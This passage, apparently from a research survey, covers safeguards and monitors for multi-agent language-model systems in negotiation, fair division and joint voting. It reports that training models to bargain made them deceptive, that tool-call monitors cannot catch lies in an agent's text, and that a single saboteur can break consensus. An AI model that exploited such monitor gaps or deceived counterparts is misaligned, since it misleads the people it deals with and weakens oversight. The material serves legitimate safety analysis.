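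| Honest negotiation | The agent never offers more than its limit | Whether the other side tells the truth |
| Fair division | The agent never accepts less than a fixed minimum | Whether everyone prefers their own share |
| Joint decision | The agent never casts two conflicting votes | Whether enough of the others vote consistently |

Few safeguards cover interactions among several agents. Only one of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared did, and only in part. Bensalem and colleagues consider the lack of such coverage the most important gap in their own proposal. They suggest adding a layer that traces every incoming instruction to a verified person. This layer could show who is behind a message, but not whether its contents are true.

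Negotiation rules can give agents a reason to be honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls a rule strategy-proof if reporting its preferences truthfully is a best response for each agent, whatever the others do. Such a rule ensures honesty only from agents that act on their interests, and the paper examines whether such guarantees hold when language models take part.

Some outcomes are impossible even with perfectly rational agents. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, in general no voluntary trading rule between them can both make honesty each side's best strategy and guarantee a sale whenever both could gain. In the paper's own experiments, training language models to get better deals made them deceptive across several training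 set-ups. Designers should therefore be wary of assuming that a counterpart trained to bargain is honest. A monitor that checks only tool calls doesn't make its own agent honest either, since the agent can lie in its text. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot stop harm contained in the agent's replies.

In fair division, an agent can guarantee on its own that it won't prefer the other's share. Suppose two assistants share a block of computing time, and one divides it while the other chooses a part. The divider can make two parts that it values equally, and the chooser can take the part it prefers. But a division in which neither would swap parts, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* calls envy-free, requires both to play sensibly. A monitor on the chooser can't stop the divider from dividing badly and ending up with the worse part.

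Joint decisions depend even more on the other agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when fewer than a third of them are faulty, where a classical algorithm would succeed. Berdoz and colleagues saw the same failure with a single saboteur. A designer could avoid some of these failures by having ordinary code exchange and count the votes, so that the language model only proposes a value. Each agent's monitor could then ensure that its agent follows the protocol. But the group would still need more than two-thirds of its agents to follow it, and one agent's monitor cannot make another agent reply.
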